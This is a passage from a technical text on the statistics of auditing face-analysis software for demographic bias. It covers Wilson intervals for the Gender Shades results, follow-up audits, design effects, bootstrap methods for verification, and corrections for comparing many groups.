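The other oddity is Face++'s 6.0% error rate on lighter-skinned women, which does not fit the same table's totals for lighter faces and for all faces. Both totals imply about 29 errors in this group, or 9.8%, so the table below uses 29. Each entry gives the approximate number of errors, then the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate.

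| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women (271) | 56: 16.3% to 25.9% | 93: 28.9% to 40.2% | 94: 29.3% to 40.5% |
| Darker-skinned men (318) | 19: 3.9% to 9.1% | 2: 0.2% to 2.3% | 38: 8.8% to 16.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women (296) | 5: 0.7% to 3.9% | 29: 6.9% to 13.7% | 21: 4.7% to 10.6% |
| Lighter-skinned men (385) | 0: 0% to 1.0% | 3: 0.3% to 2.3% | 1: 0.05% to 1.5% |

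IBM's error rates were 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. The gap is 34.4 points, with an interval of 28.9 to 40.3 points, so the headline result is strongly supported. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the rate for darker-skinned women. A Wald interval for the gap would be almost the same, but a Wald interval for lighter-skinned men alone would run from −0.2% to 0.8%, which includes impossible negative values and has an upper end well below the Wilson limit.

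Darker-skinned women also did clearly worse than the next-worst group. For Microsoft, the gap to darker-skinned men is 14.7 points (interval 9.3 to 20.3). For IBM, it is 22.7 points (16.0 to 29.4). For Face++, the gap to lighter-skinned women is 24.5 points (17.8 to 31.0). A much smaller test could have found the largest of these gaps. With 20 darker-skinned women and 20 lighter-skinned men, software with IBM's error rates on those groups would usually have shown a significant difference.

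It is much harder to put the other three groups in order. With about 300 images per group and an error rate of 1% in the better one, the smallest detectable gap is about 3.8 points. Some of the differences are larger than that, and IBM and Face++ both did significantly worse on lighter-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But every product has a pair of neighbours whose order is doubtful:

- Face++ made two errors on darker-skinned men and three on lighter-skinned men, so its "best" group could be either.
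- Microsoft's order of lighter-skinned men and lighter-skinned women depends on five photographs.
- IBM's error rate was 4.9 points higher on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned women, and the interval barely excludes zero. With one error fewer on the men, the difference would not have been significant.

A single wrong gender label could therefore change the result of the IBM comparison. Correcting for multiple comparisons would widen all of these intervals, but the gaps for darker-skinned women are large enough to remain statistically significant.

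The order of the groups by error rate also differs among the three products. Microsoft and IBM made more errors on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned women. Face++ did the opposite, by a margin far too large to be chance. Darker-skinned women had the highest error rate in the test, but the broader claims that the products do worse on women than on men, or on darker faces than on lighter ones, are false for some pairs of groups.

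Buolamwini and Gebru deliberately used posed, well-lit pictures and expected higher error rates on less constrained ones.

### The South African check

Across the whole benchmark, skin type almost coincides with continent. About 263 of the 271 darker-skinned women sat in African parliaments, and about 269 of the 296 lighter-skinned women sat in European ones. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, so the gap could have come partly from the photographs. The same problem can arise when someone building a benchmark fills one group from a second source.

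Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African members, whose portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and comparable in resolution with the European ones. South Africa was also the only country with a substantial number of both lighter and darker faces. The reconstructed error counts are:

| South African group | Images | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 154 | 37 | 55 | 51 |
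| Darker-skinned men | 192 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 64 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three products classified all 27 lighter-skinned women correctly. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 11%, and the upper end of the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is 12.8%. The products were all tested on the same 27 faces, so their results don't count as 81 independent tests. If those faces were unusually easy to classify, that would have raised all three scores.

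Buolamwini and Gebru note that within South Africa IBM did best on lighter-skinned women, with an error rate of 0.0%, compared with 1.6% for lighter-skinned men. That reverses the order in the full benchmark, but the difference is one misclassified photograph of a man. The 0.0% is based on only 27 images. IBM's error rate on lighter-skinned women in the full benchmark was 7.1%, and software with that error rate would get 27 images right in a row about 14% of the time. The exact intervals extend up to 12.8% for the women and 8.4% for the men.

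Even so, the most important gap, between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women, remains. IBM's error rate was 33 points higher on darker-skinned women (interval 19 to 41). Microsoft had the smallest gap, at 24 points (10 to 31). Differences in photographs between countries can't explain a gap within one country, unless the portraits there also differed by skin type.

The check is weaker evidence that the photographs had no effect at all. IBM's error rate was 33.1% on the South African darker-skinned women and, by subtraction, 36.8% on the 117 from other countries. These rates are similar, but the Wald interval for the difference is wide, from 8 points lower in the other countries to 15 points higher. Buolamwini and Gebru claim only that image characteristics do not fully account for the gaps, which is about as much as the data support. They also leave open whether skin itself is the cause,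 since darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

### The follow-up audits

The classifiers in these tables are out of date. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and IBM later left the market. The error rates are useful for learning what one can conclude from a group of 271, but not for judging current products.

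*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018. Error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 points. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The paper also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women was 31.4% (85 of 271, with an interval of 26% to 37%), and that of Kairos, a smaller face-recognition company, was 22.5% (61 of 271, with an interval of 18% to 28%).

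These improvements are far too large to be due to chance in sampling, especially as the later versions were tested on the same portraits. But the benchmark is fixed and public, so a company can improve on official portraits of politicians without improving as much elsewhere, and no interval computed from those portraits will show this.

Choices about what to count can also outweigh sampling error. In its own replica of the test, IBM counted only answers above a 99% confidence threshold and reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, while the audit found 17.0%. According to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*, Amazon objected that the auditors had not used the latest version of its software, and that its own test had produced no false matches at the recommended 99% threshold. The objection about versions is fair, but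 the lack of false matches is not relevant, because matching faces is a different task from classifying gender.

By October 2019, the gaps in gender classification had become too small to measure for Microsoft and Amazon. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested both companies and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities, with 20 people and 400 images in each group. Microsoft's accuracy was 100% for three groups and 99.75% for darker-skinned women, a gap of 0.25 points, or one image. Amazon's gap was 0.5 points, or two images. A one-image gap would be weak evidence even if all 400 images were independent, and the true margins are wider because there are 20 images of each person. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points. For age estimation, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may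 fix only the tasks on which auditors have publicly tested them.

### Overlapping intervals and equivalence

Two groups can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is conclusive only when the intervals are separate. In the 2017 results for IBM, the interval for darker-skinned men (8.8% to 16.0%) overlaps the one for lighter-skinned women (4.7% to 10.6%), but the interval for the gap runs from 0.2 to 9.5 percentage points, which excludes zero.

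Two groups' 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the gap between the groups is significant, because standard errors combine as squares. Suppose both groups have a standard error of 2 points. Their intervals overlap until the measured gap reaches 1.96 × (2 + 2), or 7.8 points. But the gap becomes significant at 1.96 × √(2² + 2²), or 5.5 points, because the two estimates are unlikely to have large errors in opposite directions at once. Checking for overlap would miss a significant gap between 5.5 and 7.8 points, so the tester should always compute an interval for the gap.

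A gap interval that includes zero does not show that two groups have equal accuracy. With 20 of 22 correct for the older women and 2,675 of 2,972 for the younger ones, the measured accuracies differ by less than a point, but the older women's true accuracy could still be 18 points lower or 8 points higher than the younger women's. If a vendor reports "no significant difference" from such a test, the result mostly reflects the small number of older women.

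An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the true gap is at least as large as a margin chosen in advance. The margin is the largest gap that would be acceptable in practice, say 5 points. The tester then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a gap of 5 points or more in the first group's favour and one against the same gap in the second group's favour. Passing both means that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5% on one side. Small groups make equality harder to claim because their wide intervals extend beyond the margin.

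Face++'s error rates in 2017 were 0.6% for darker-skinned men and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +1.2 points. This supports equivalence within a margin of 2 points, which is a stronger statement than "not significantly different", but it doesn't show that the rates are similar in proportion. When errors are this rare, one rate could be several times the other and the gap would still be under 2 points, so a margin for very accurate software may need to be a ratio.

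A gap can also be statistically significant but acceptably small. Microsoft's gap of 1.5 points in August 2018 corresponds to about four errors on darker-skinned women and none on lighter-skinned men. The 90% interval is roughly 0.4 to 3.2 points, which excludes zero but lies within a 5-point margin. Whether 5 points is tolerable depends on how the software is used, and the tester has to decide that before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to pick a margin just wide enough to pass.

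Showing equivalence takes about as many images as finding a gap of the same size. If both groups have a true accuracy of 90%, an equivalence test with a 5-point margin requires 617 images per group for an 80% chance of passing. A 10-point margin requires 155, and a 1-point margin more than 15,000. If the true accuracies are 90% and 88%, still well within the 5-point margin, the requirement rises from 617 to about 1,340 images per group. For FairFace's 22 older women, compared with 2,972 younger ones, the smallest margin with an 80% chance of passing is about 19 points, even if the software works equally well on both groups.

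## Several images per person, and pairs of images

The standard errors and intervals so far assume that test items are independent, but two photographs of one person are not. If a gender classifier mislabels a woman because of her short hair, it will probably mislabel her next photograph too, so the second photograph adds less information than a photograph of someone new. Counting both as independent items makes the margin of error too narrow.

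### The design effect

Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the software's scores, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, on two images of the same person. It is 0 if an error on one image makes an error on the other no more likely. It is 1 if the software gets either all of a person's images right or all of them wrong. With *m* images per person, each image has *m* − 1 partners, and each partner adds ρ times the variance of a single score. The variance of the measured accuracy is therefore larger than for independent images by the factor

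1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this the design effect. Dividing the number of images by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would give the same precision.

With 60 images of 10 people, six per person, and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, so the 60 images carry as much information as 24 independent ones. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 6.1 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for 60 independent images.

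FHIBE also averages six images per main participant, so at the same ρ every standard error computed from its image counts should be about 58% larger. Its 96 images of people with ancestry in Oceania would be equivalent to about 38 independent images. If its groups were even, each would have 206 images, equivalent to about 82.

Balanced Faces in the Wild has 25 images of each of 100 people per group. If a tester used it for a task that scores single images, such as gender classification, the design effect would be 8.2. Each group's 2,500 images would be worth 305. Here is how the number of images per person affects a group of 100 people, with ρ = 0.3 and 90% accuracy:

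| Images per person | Images in the group | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 500 | 227 | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 270 | 1.8 points |
| 25 | 2,500 | 305 | 1.7 points |
| Unlimited | – | 333 | 1.6 points |

Treating the 2,500 images as independent would give a standard error of 0.6 points, about a third of the correct value. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of people divided by ρ, however many photographs each person supplies.

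The value 0.3 is only an illustration. Ten frames from one video will have a much higher ρ than ten pictures taken over twenty years. If everyone has the same number of images, the tester can find the standard error without guessing ρ, by computing each person's accuracy, taking the standard deviation of those accuracies across people, and dividing it by the square root of the number of people. This standard error already includes the effect of the correlation.

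This method fails when the software makes no errors, because every person's accuracy is then 100% and the standard deviation is zero. In the October 2019 audit of celebrity photographs, Microsoft's gender classifier made no errors on three groups, each with 400 images of only 20 people. If the 400 images were independent, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be 0.75%. With ρ = 0.3, they are equivalent to about 60 independent images, and the limit is about 5%. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to 20, and the limit would be 14%. The results for those three groups can't show which limit is right.

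### Capping the images per person

Capping the number of images per person can reduce the standard error, unlike capping the number per group. Suppose a group has 100 images of 10 people, with 55 of one person and 5 of each of the others. The formula still works if *m* is replaced by the sum of the squared image counts divided by the total, which is 32.5 here. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 10.45, so the 100 images are equivalent to fewer than 10 independent ones. Capping everyone at five images leaves only 50, but they are equivalent to about 23 independent ones.

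The cap helps because it stops one face from dominating the average. Giving each person equal weight works slightly better because it also uses the surplus photographs, making the images worth 23.4 instead of 22.7. Both methods measure accuracy for the average person, which benchmark readers usually want, rather than for the average photograph. As with a cap per group, the main advantage of a cap per person is that it reduces computation, especially in verification.

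Fogliato and colleagues used MORPH, a collection of police mugshots, to estimate how many people a test needs to measure a false non-match rate of 1% with a given margin of error. It needs about 820 people with 5 images each, 400 with 10, or 300 with 15. Going from 5 to 10 images per person halves the number of people without increasing the total number of images, but going from 10 to 15 increases the total from about 4,000 to 4,500. They conclude that returns diminish beyond 10 to 15 images per person. The right number will be lower if each person's photographs all come from one session, because they will vary less than MORPH's mugshots, which for some people were taken years apart.

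By this standard, Balanced Faces in the Wild has more images per person (25) than a test needs. If its 2,500 images per group were spread over 250 people, they would be worth 676 independent images at ρ = 0.3, more than twice as many as now. But the builder would have to find another 150 people for each group, and people are usually harder to find than images.

### Counting pairs

In verification, the number of test items grows much faster than the number of people. A person with *m* images supplies *m*(*m* − 1)/2 same-person pairs. A group of *G* people contains *G*(*G* − 1)/2 pairs of people, and each pair supplies *m*² pairs of images. The table assumes six images per person for FHIBE.

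| Group | People | Same-person image pairs | Pairs of different people | Different-person image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE, ancestry in Oceania | 11 | 165 | 55 | 1,980 |
| Balanced Faces in the Wild, any group | 100 | 30,000 | 4,950 | 3,093,750 |
| FHIBE, aged 18 to 29 | 895 | 13,425 | 400,065 | 14,402,340 |

Small groups are an even bigger problem here than in classification. The youngest FHIBE group has 81 times as many people as the Oceania group but over 7,000 times as many pairs of different people. Pairs of people from different groups can't make up the shortage, because a group's false match rate normally covers pairs in which both people belong to the group. Telling an old man from a young woman is too easy to substitute for telling apart two people from the same group.

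All three million pairs come from the same 100 people. Some people have faces that resemble many others, and one such person, whom biometrics researchers call a wolf, can cause false matches in thousands of pairs. If the group happens to include a larger share of wolves than the population it represents, its measured false match rate will be too high, and more photographs of the same people won't correct it.

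Suppose the false match rate is 1%, and people's individual rates vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each pair involves two people, so the chance variation in who is in the group counts twice, and the standard error is at least

2 × (standard deviation of individual rates) / √*G*

For 100 people, this error is 0.2 points. The usual formula, which treats the 3,093,750 pairs as independent, gives 0.006 points, 35 times too small. Halving the error to 0.1 points would take 400 people. With errors of 0.2 points in both groups, a test could be expected to detect the gap only if one group's false match rate were more than twice the other's.

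Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, turns this into an effective number of pairs. When people differ a lot, all the pairs from *G* people are worth about

*G* / (4κ × false match rate)

independent ones, where κ is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of individual rates to their mean. In the example κ is 1, so the three million pairs are worth about 2,500. Khazem tested the consequences on photographs of products, birds, cars and landmarks rather than faces. A common way of setting the threshold, which treats pairs as independent, should have kept the false match rate under its limit in 95% of random draws of the calibration data. In the worst case it failed in 55% of them.

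Same-person pairs have a similar problem. If one of a person's 25 photographs is too blurred to match anything, 24 of that person's 300 pairs fail together.

Identity errors can distort results even more. FHIBE gives separate identifiers to the main participant and to a second person in the picture, so a few people have two identifiers. Hutiri and Hoag therefore advise leaving photographs of two people out of verification tests. If one of the 11 people in the Oceania group were listed twice, with six photographs under each identifier, the software would correctly accept most of the 36 pairs that combine a photograph from each identifier, but the test would count these as false matches. This could add almost 2 percentage points to the group's false match rate.

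### Resampling people

The bootstrap is a way to estimate uncertainty without a formula. The tester draws many artificial samples from the data at hand, recomputes the result on each, and sees how much it varies. Since people are the independent units, the tester has to draw people, not pairs. One version, the vertex bootstrap, comes from research on social networks. For a group of 100 people it works like this:

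1. Draw 100 people at random from the group, returning each to the pool before the next draw. Some people come up two or three times, and about 37 do not come up at all.
2. For the false non-match rate, average the individual rates of the people drawn, counting someone twice if they came up twice.
3. For the false match rate, pair every draw with every other draw. If the two are different people, use the share of their image pairs that the software accepted. If they are the same person, use the group's overall false match rate instead.
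4. Repeat the first three steps 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

For a gap between two groups, the tester draws people separately from each group in every round and subtracts one group's rate from the other's. If the tester also used these people to choose the threshold, the tester has to choose it again in each round, because a different set of people would have led to a different threshold.

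Simpler versions of the bootstrap can make intervals too narrow. Drawing individual pairs treats them as independent, which can understate the variance. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), a paper on how to report verification results, uses ordinary bootstrap intervals and lists this as a limitation. An older method, the subsets bootstrap, draws people and includes every pair that involves each of them, whether or not the other person was drawn, so only one side of each pair varies from round to round. By Fogliato and colleagues' formulas, this captures only about a quarter of the variance of the false match rate in a large sample, so the interval is about half as wide as it should be.

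Conti and Clémençon (2024), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Similarity Scoring*, describe another failure, which occurs when the tester redraws each person's images. If a person has six images and the tester draws six with replacement, some images come up twice. The software compares these photographs with themselves, which gives a perfect similarity score and can never be a false non-match. The chance that two draws are the same image is one in six, so the bootstrap results centre on a false non-match rate one-sixth too low. If the measured rate is 6%, they centre on 5%. On their version of MORPH, which has about four images per person, the 95% confidence band mostly failed to include even the measured error rates.

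Their correction re-centres the bootstrap results. The tester recomputes the false non-match rate on the original data with every photograph also paired with itself, which gives 5% in the example, and then compares each bootstrap result with 5% rather than 6%. A result of 5.4% has an error of +0.4 points, and adding this to the measured 6% gives a corrected result of 6.4%. The tester computes the interval from these corrected results. On 200 simulated datasets, the interval contained the true value about as often as it should.

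This procedure keeps the same people in every round and redraws only their photographs. It therefore measures how much the result depends on the choice of photographs, but not on the choice of people. For a group of 100 people, the choice of people is usually the main source of uncertainty, so a tester who wants to generalise to other people should use the version that draws people.

### Uncertainty in fairness measures

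Conti and Clémençon also applied their method to four measures that NIST has used to summarise gaps between groups. One is the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest, and another is the ratio of the highest rate to the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. They recommend the geometric-mean version because it almost always had the smallest standard deviation relative to its value.

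Part of this advantage is arithmetic. Their main comparison used two groups, women and men. With two groups, the ratio of the highest rate to the geometric mean is the square root of the ratio of the highest to the lowest, so when the highest-to-lowest ratio is 4, the other is 2. Taking a square root roughly halves the relative uncertainty, but it adds no information, and the two measures will always rank two systems in the same order. The argument for the geometric mean is better with more groups, because it depends less on a single lowest rate, which may come from a handful of errors. Neither measure works if a group has no errors, as will often happen in small groups, because both then divide by zero.

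Their experiments also show that verification results can easily mislead. They split MORPH into two halves with the same people in both. The face-recognition model ArcFace outperformed another model, CosFace, on the first half but did worse than it on the second. They also compared ArcFace with a third model on the ratio between women's and men's false non-match rates. Over a range of thresholds, ArcFace had the smaller measured gap but the higher upper limit. A buyer who must stay under a legal maximum might reasonably prefer the third model at those thresholds.

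### How often the intervals are right

Fogliato and colleagues compared six kinds of interval on simulated data with 50 people and five images each, which gives about 31,000 different-person pairs. They recommend a Wilson interval adjusted for the correlation between pairs. The tester estimates the variance of the error rate, including the part due to shared people, and converts it to an effective sample size:

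*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / variance

This effective sample size then replaces *n* in the Wilson formula. Its minimum is the number of people for the false non-match rate, and half that number for the false match rate, because 100 people can always form 50 pairs with nobody in common. For a measured false match rate of 1% and an effective sample size of 2,500, the interval is 0.68% to 1.47%. An ordinary Wilson interval for three million pairs would be 0.99% to 1.01%.

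In the simulations, the adjusted interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time. For false match rates, the intervals from the ordinary Wilson method, the subsets bootstrap and a two-stage variant of that bootstrap were all too narrow. In one example, the underlying false match rate was 10% for both algorithms, but any of these three methods could have led a tester to conclude that one was worse.

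Adding people made the ordinary Wilson interval less reliable. The interval narrows as the number of pairs increases, and that number grows with the square of the number of people. The actual error shrinks much more slowly, so on a larger benchmark the interval makes the estimate look more accurate than it is.

The vertex bootstrap worked well when errors were common, but not when they were rare. At a false match rate of 0.1%, its intervals were too wide to be useful. At a false non-match rate of 0.1%, many samples had no errors. The bootstrap interval, like the Wald interval, has zero width for such samples, so it missed the true rate far too often.

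In tests on samples of 50 people from MORPH, all the intervals, including the recommended one, contained the true false non-match rate less often than they should have when that rate was 1%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that mugshots taken on the same day may share a camera, background and lighting, which would make even different people's results correlated. They also had to estimate the "true" rates from limited data. The adjusted Wilson interval is still the best default, but its 95% coverage is only approximate when a group has just 50 people.

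### False match rates near one in a million

Border control and similar uses need false match rates around one in a million. A benchmark can measure such a rate only if it produces some false matches. Biometrics researchers use two rules of thumb for how many are enough, at least 10 or at least 30 expected errors. With 10 errors, the margin of error is still about ±62% of the rate, and with 30 it is about ±36%.

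In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) calculate how many people each rule requires, counting each pair of people once. The last column adds what a group of 100 people would supply.

| False match rate | People needed for 10 errors | People needed for 30 errors | Expected errors with 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 448 | 776 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,415 | 2,450 | 0.05 |
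| 1 in a million | 4,473 | 7,747 | 0.005 |

FHIBE's 1,981 people are too few to measure an error rate of one in a million, even with all groups combined. A group of 100 people is enough to measure a rate of about 1 in 500. Comparing groups takes more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's error rate is double another's, a test needs about 25 expected errors in the group with the lower rate. If that rate is one in a million, each group needs about 7,000 people.

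These figures are minimums, because pairs that share a person aren't fully independent. Dai and colleagues measured this effect in IJB-C, a widely used verification benchmark, by resampling its 3,531 people 1,000 times. Its official test has 15.6 million different-person comparisons. At a false match rate of one in a million, these were equivalent to about 2.7 million independent comparisons, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 3.9 million. The 15 false matches at that threshold carried only about as much information as three independent ones. Papers still report IJB-C results at this false match rate.

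At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the same comparisons gave only as much information as 1.2 million independent ones. Pairs are closer to independent at strict thresholds because false matches are so rare that few people are in more than one. But the remaining false matches are also concentrated in fewer people. Dai and colleagues' figures imply that the standard deviation of individual false match rates is about twice the average at 1 in 10,000 and about ten times the average at one in a million. A tester therefore can't safely assume that a gap measured at a loose threshold, where a small group has enough errors, will be the same at a strict one.

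Estimating a rate precisely takes far more data than estimating it roughly. Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets*, estimate that the number of pairs needed to get within about 6% of the true rate is 1,000 divided by that rate, or a billion pairs for a rate of one in a million. Their rule treats the pairs as independent. Even under that assumption, a group would need about 45,000 people to supply a billion different pairs of people.

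### One threshold for every group

Testers can't set a strict threshold from a small group's data alone, so they usually apply one threshold to all groups, as NIST does. Robinson and colleagues did this with Balanced Faces in the Wild and found rates up to 200% away from the average. The largest difference was for White men at a target rate of 1 in 10,000. Setting a separate threshold for each group nearly eliminated the differences.

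The 200% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, so one pair makes up about 2 in 10,000. If the software always accepted the photographs of one pair of lookalikes as a match, the group's false match rate could rise from 1 to 3 in 10,000, an increase of 200%. Gaps at looser thresholds, such as 1 in 100, depend on many more people. Setting a separate threshold for each group has the same weakness, since a threshold for 1 in 10,000 set on 100 people depends on the few most similar pairs among them. It also requires knowing each person's group when the software is used.

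The shared threshold has its own sampling error, which shifts both error rates in all groups together. A bootstrap for the gap should therefore redraw the people in every group, reset the shared threshold, and then recompute each group's rates.

The threshold can also be wrong because people in the test set appear in the software's training data. Dai and colleagues tested a model on a large celebrity dataset, then removed the people who were also in its training data. At a false match rate of one in a million, the false non-match rate rose from 1.4% to 19.1%. Removing the same number of people at random made almost no difference. Training had made the model better at telling apart the people it was trained on, so the most similar pairs of different people among them scored lower, and the threshold was set too low for everyone else. If one group has more people from the training data than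 another, a shared threshold will give it fewer false matches for that reason alone. This could have affected Robinson and colleagues' results, because they trained their software on one celebrity dataset and tested it on faces from another, and the two are known to have people in common.

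## Comparing many groups at once

Reports on a benchmark often lead with its best-to-worst gap, the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy. Even if the software works equally well on everyone, chance produces a gap because some groups happen to get easier photographs than others. With more groups, the highest and lowest accuracies tend to lie further apart by chance.

### How the gap grows with the number of groups

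If true accuracy is 90% everywhere and each group has 100 images, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points. On a normal curve, the highest and lowest of 4 independent results are about 2.1 standard errors apart on average, and the highest and lowest of 126 are about 5.2 apart. Binomial probabilities give nearly the same gaps:

| Number of groups | Expected gap, 100 images each | Expected gap, 640 images each |
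|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.1 points | 2.4 points |
| 14 | 10.1 points | 4.0 points |
| 126 | 15.3 points | 6.1 points |

With a fixed number of images, adding groups widens the gap even more because each group also gets smaller. If a tester divides 12,600 photographs into 4 groups, software that is equally accurate on every group will show a gap of about 1 point. Dividing the same photographs into 126 groups raises the gap to 15 points.

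Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated comparisons among many groups by splitting 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. They tested six measures of the differences between groups, including the best-to-worst difference and ratio, and all six were too high on average. If every group had a true accuracy of 90%, the expected best-to-worst gap would rise from about 2 percentage points with 5 groups to about 26 with 150.

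The bias is small when the true gap is much larger than the standard errors, as with IBM's 34-point gap in *Gender Shades*.

Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance of accuracy across groups, which is easier to correct. Sampling error inflates this variance by the average of the groups' squared standard errors, so the tester subtracts that average. For example, if 126 groups of 100 images each all have a true accuracy of 90%, each group's standard error is 3 points, and the measured accuracies have a variance of about 9 squared points. Subtracting 3² leaves roughly zero, which matches the true variance.

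An ordinary bootstrap doesn't give a valid interval for this variance, because resampling the test results adds sampling error a second time. In simulations with 100 groups with equal true performance, the 95% intervals never contained the true value of zero, even with the correction. Subtracting about twice the squared standard errors in each bootstrap round solved the problem. On US census data, the uncorrected intervals suggested that a model predicting income had different true positive rates by race and by age, but the intervals with the double correction included zero.

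### FairFace's log ratio

Kärkkäinen and Joo summarise the gap as a ratio. Their "maximum accuracy disparity" is the largest log ratio between any two groups' accuracies:

ε = max log( accuracy of group *j* / accuracy of group *k* )

The FairFace paper tested gender classifiers on at least 21,000 photographs from outside the FairFace dataset, divided into 14 groups by race and gender. The accuracy of the classifier trained on FairFace ranged from 87.3% for East Asian men to 99.1% for Middle Eastern men. The paper reports an ε of 0.055 for this classifier, which is consistent with base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms would give 0.127, which happens to match the value reported for the classifier trained on UTKFace. New results are comparable with these only if they use the same base.

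Most of the 0.055 probably reflects real differences in accuracy between groups. If every group had 1,500 images and the same true accuracy of 94.4%, the average in the paper's table, chance would produce an ε of only about 0.009. The table does not give group sizes, and a few small groups could raise that figure. But chance would explain the full 0.055 only if the 14 groups had about 45 images each.

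Values of ε from benchmarks with different numbers of groups are not comparable. If a benchmark has 126 groups of 100 images and true accuracy is 90% in every group, the expected ε is about 0.075. Software that is equally accurate for every group would therefore look less fair on that benchmark than the FairFace classifier does on 14 groups. The same upward bias affects NIST's ratio of the worst to the best false match rate across regions, age groups and sexes.

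Ratios of accuracies also make differences in error rates look small. The FairFace classifier was 1.14 times as accurate for Middle Eastern men as for East Asian men, but its error rate was 14 times as high for East Asian men.

### Why the worst group is often small

Small groups have larger standard errors, so they are more likely to have the highest or lowest measured accuracy. FairFace's 14 groups of people over 70 average 60 training images each. If a benchmark had 14 groups of 60 images and 112 groups of 640, all with a true accuracy of 90%, one of the small groups would have the lowest score about 95% of the time. The group with the highest score would usually be small too.

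Researchers who search clinical trials for groups of patients harmed by a treatment have the same problem. In a simulated trial where the treatment harmed nobody, *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) found that picking the most extreme subgroup favoured the smallest candidates. After random perturbations of the data, the search typically picked the same subgroup only about 20% of the time, partly because many candidates were nearly identical.

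Small groups may still be worse served, so a low score for one is a reason to collect more photographs of it.

A group chosen for its low score will usually do better on new photographs, even if the software hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression towards the mean. For example, if the true accuracies of 126 groups vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each group has 100 images, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 81%, but the true accuracy of that group will average about 87%. A second test of the same software would therefore show an improvement of about 6 points on average.

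*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) calls the exaggeration in the first result the "winner's curse" and adds that an ordinary confidence interval for the chosen subgroup contains the true value less often than it should. Partial pooling reduces the exaggeration by moving extreme estimates towards those of related groups.

### What corrections cost in missed gaps

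Testing many gaps for significance also produces false findings. There are 126 × 125 / 2 = 7,875 pairs among 126 groups. Even if accuracy is the same for every group, about 394 of these pairs will differ significantly at the 5% level. Comparing each group with a single reference group requires only 125 comparisons and produces about 6 false findings.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. For 125 comparisons, the threshold is 0.0004, so a gap has to exceed 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.96. For all 7,875 pairs, it has to exceed 4.5. With 100 images in each of two groups and 90% accuracy in the better one, the smallest detectable gap rises from 15 points for a single comparison to 25 for 125 comparisons and 31 for 7,875. A tester who can name the important comparisons in advance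 should therefore test only those.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer gaps. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/125, the second with 0.05/124, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. When most groups have no gap, the thresholds barely change, so the gain is small.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/125, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/125, and the *k*th smallest with 0.05 × *k*/125. The tester finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then reports its gap and every gap with a smaller p-value.

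Here is what each method would find on average if 10 of 125 groups had a true accuracy of 75% and the rest had 90%. Each group has 100 images, and the reference group, also at 90%, is very large.

| Method | Real gaps found, out of 10 | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9.3 | 5.8 |
| Bonferroni | 4.7 | 0.05 |
| Holm | 4.7 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 6.8 | 0.3 |

Bonferroni misses more than half of the real gaps, although each is 15 points wide. Benjamini–Hochberg finds about two more, but adds one false finding in every three or four benchmarks like this one.

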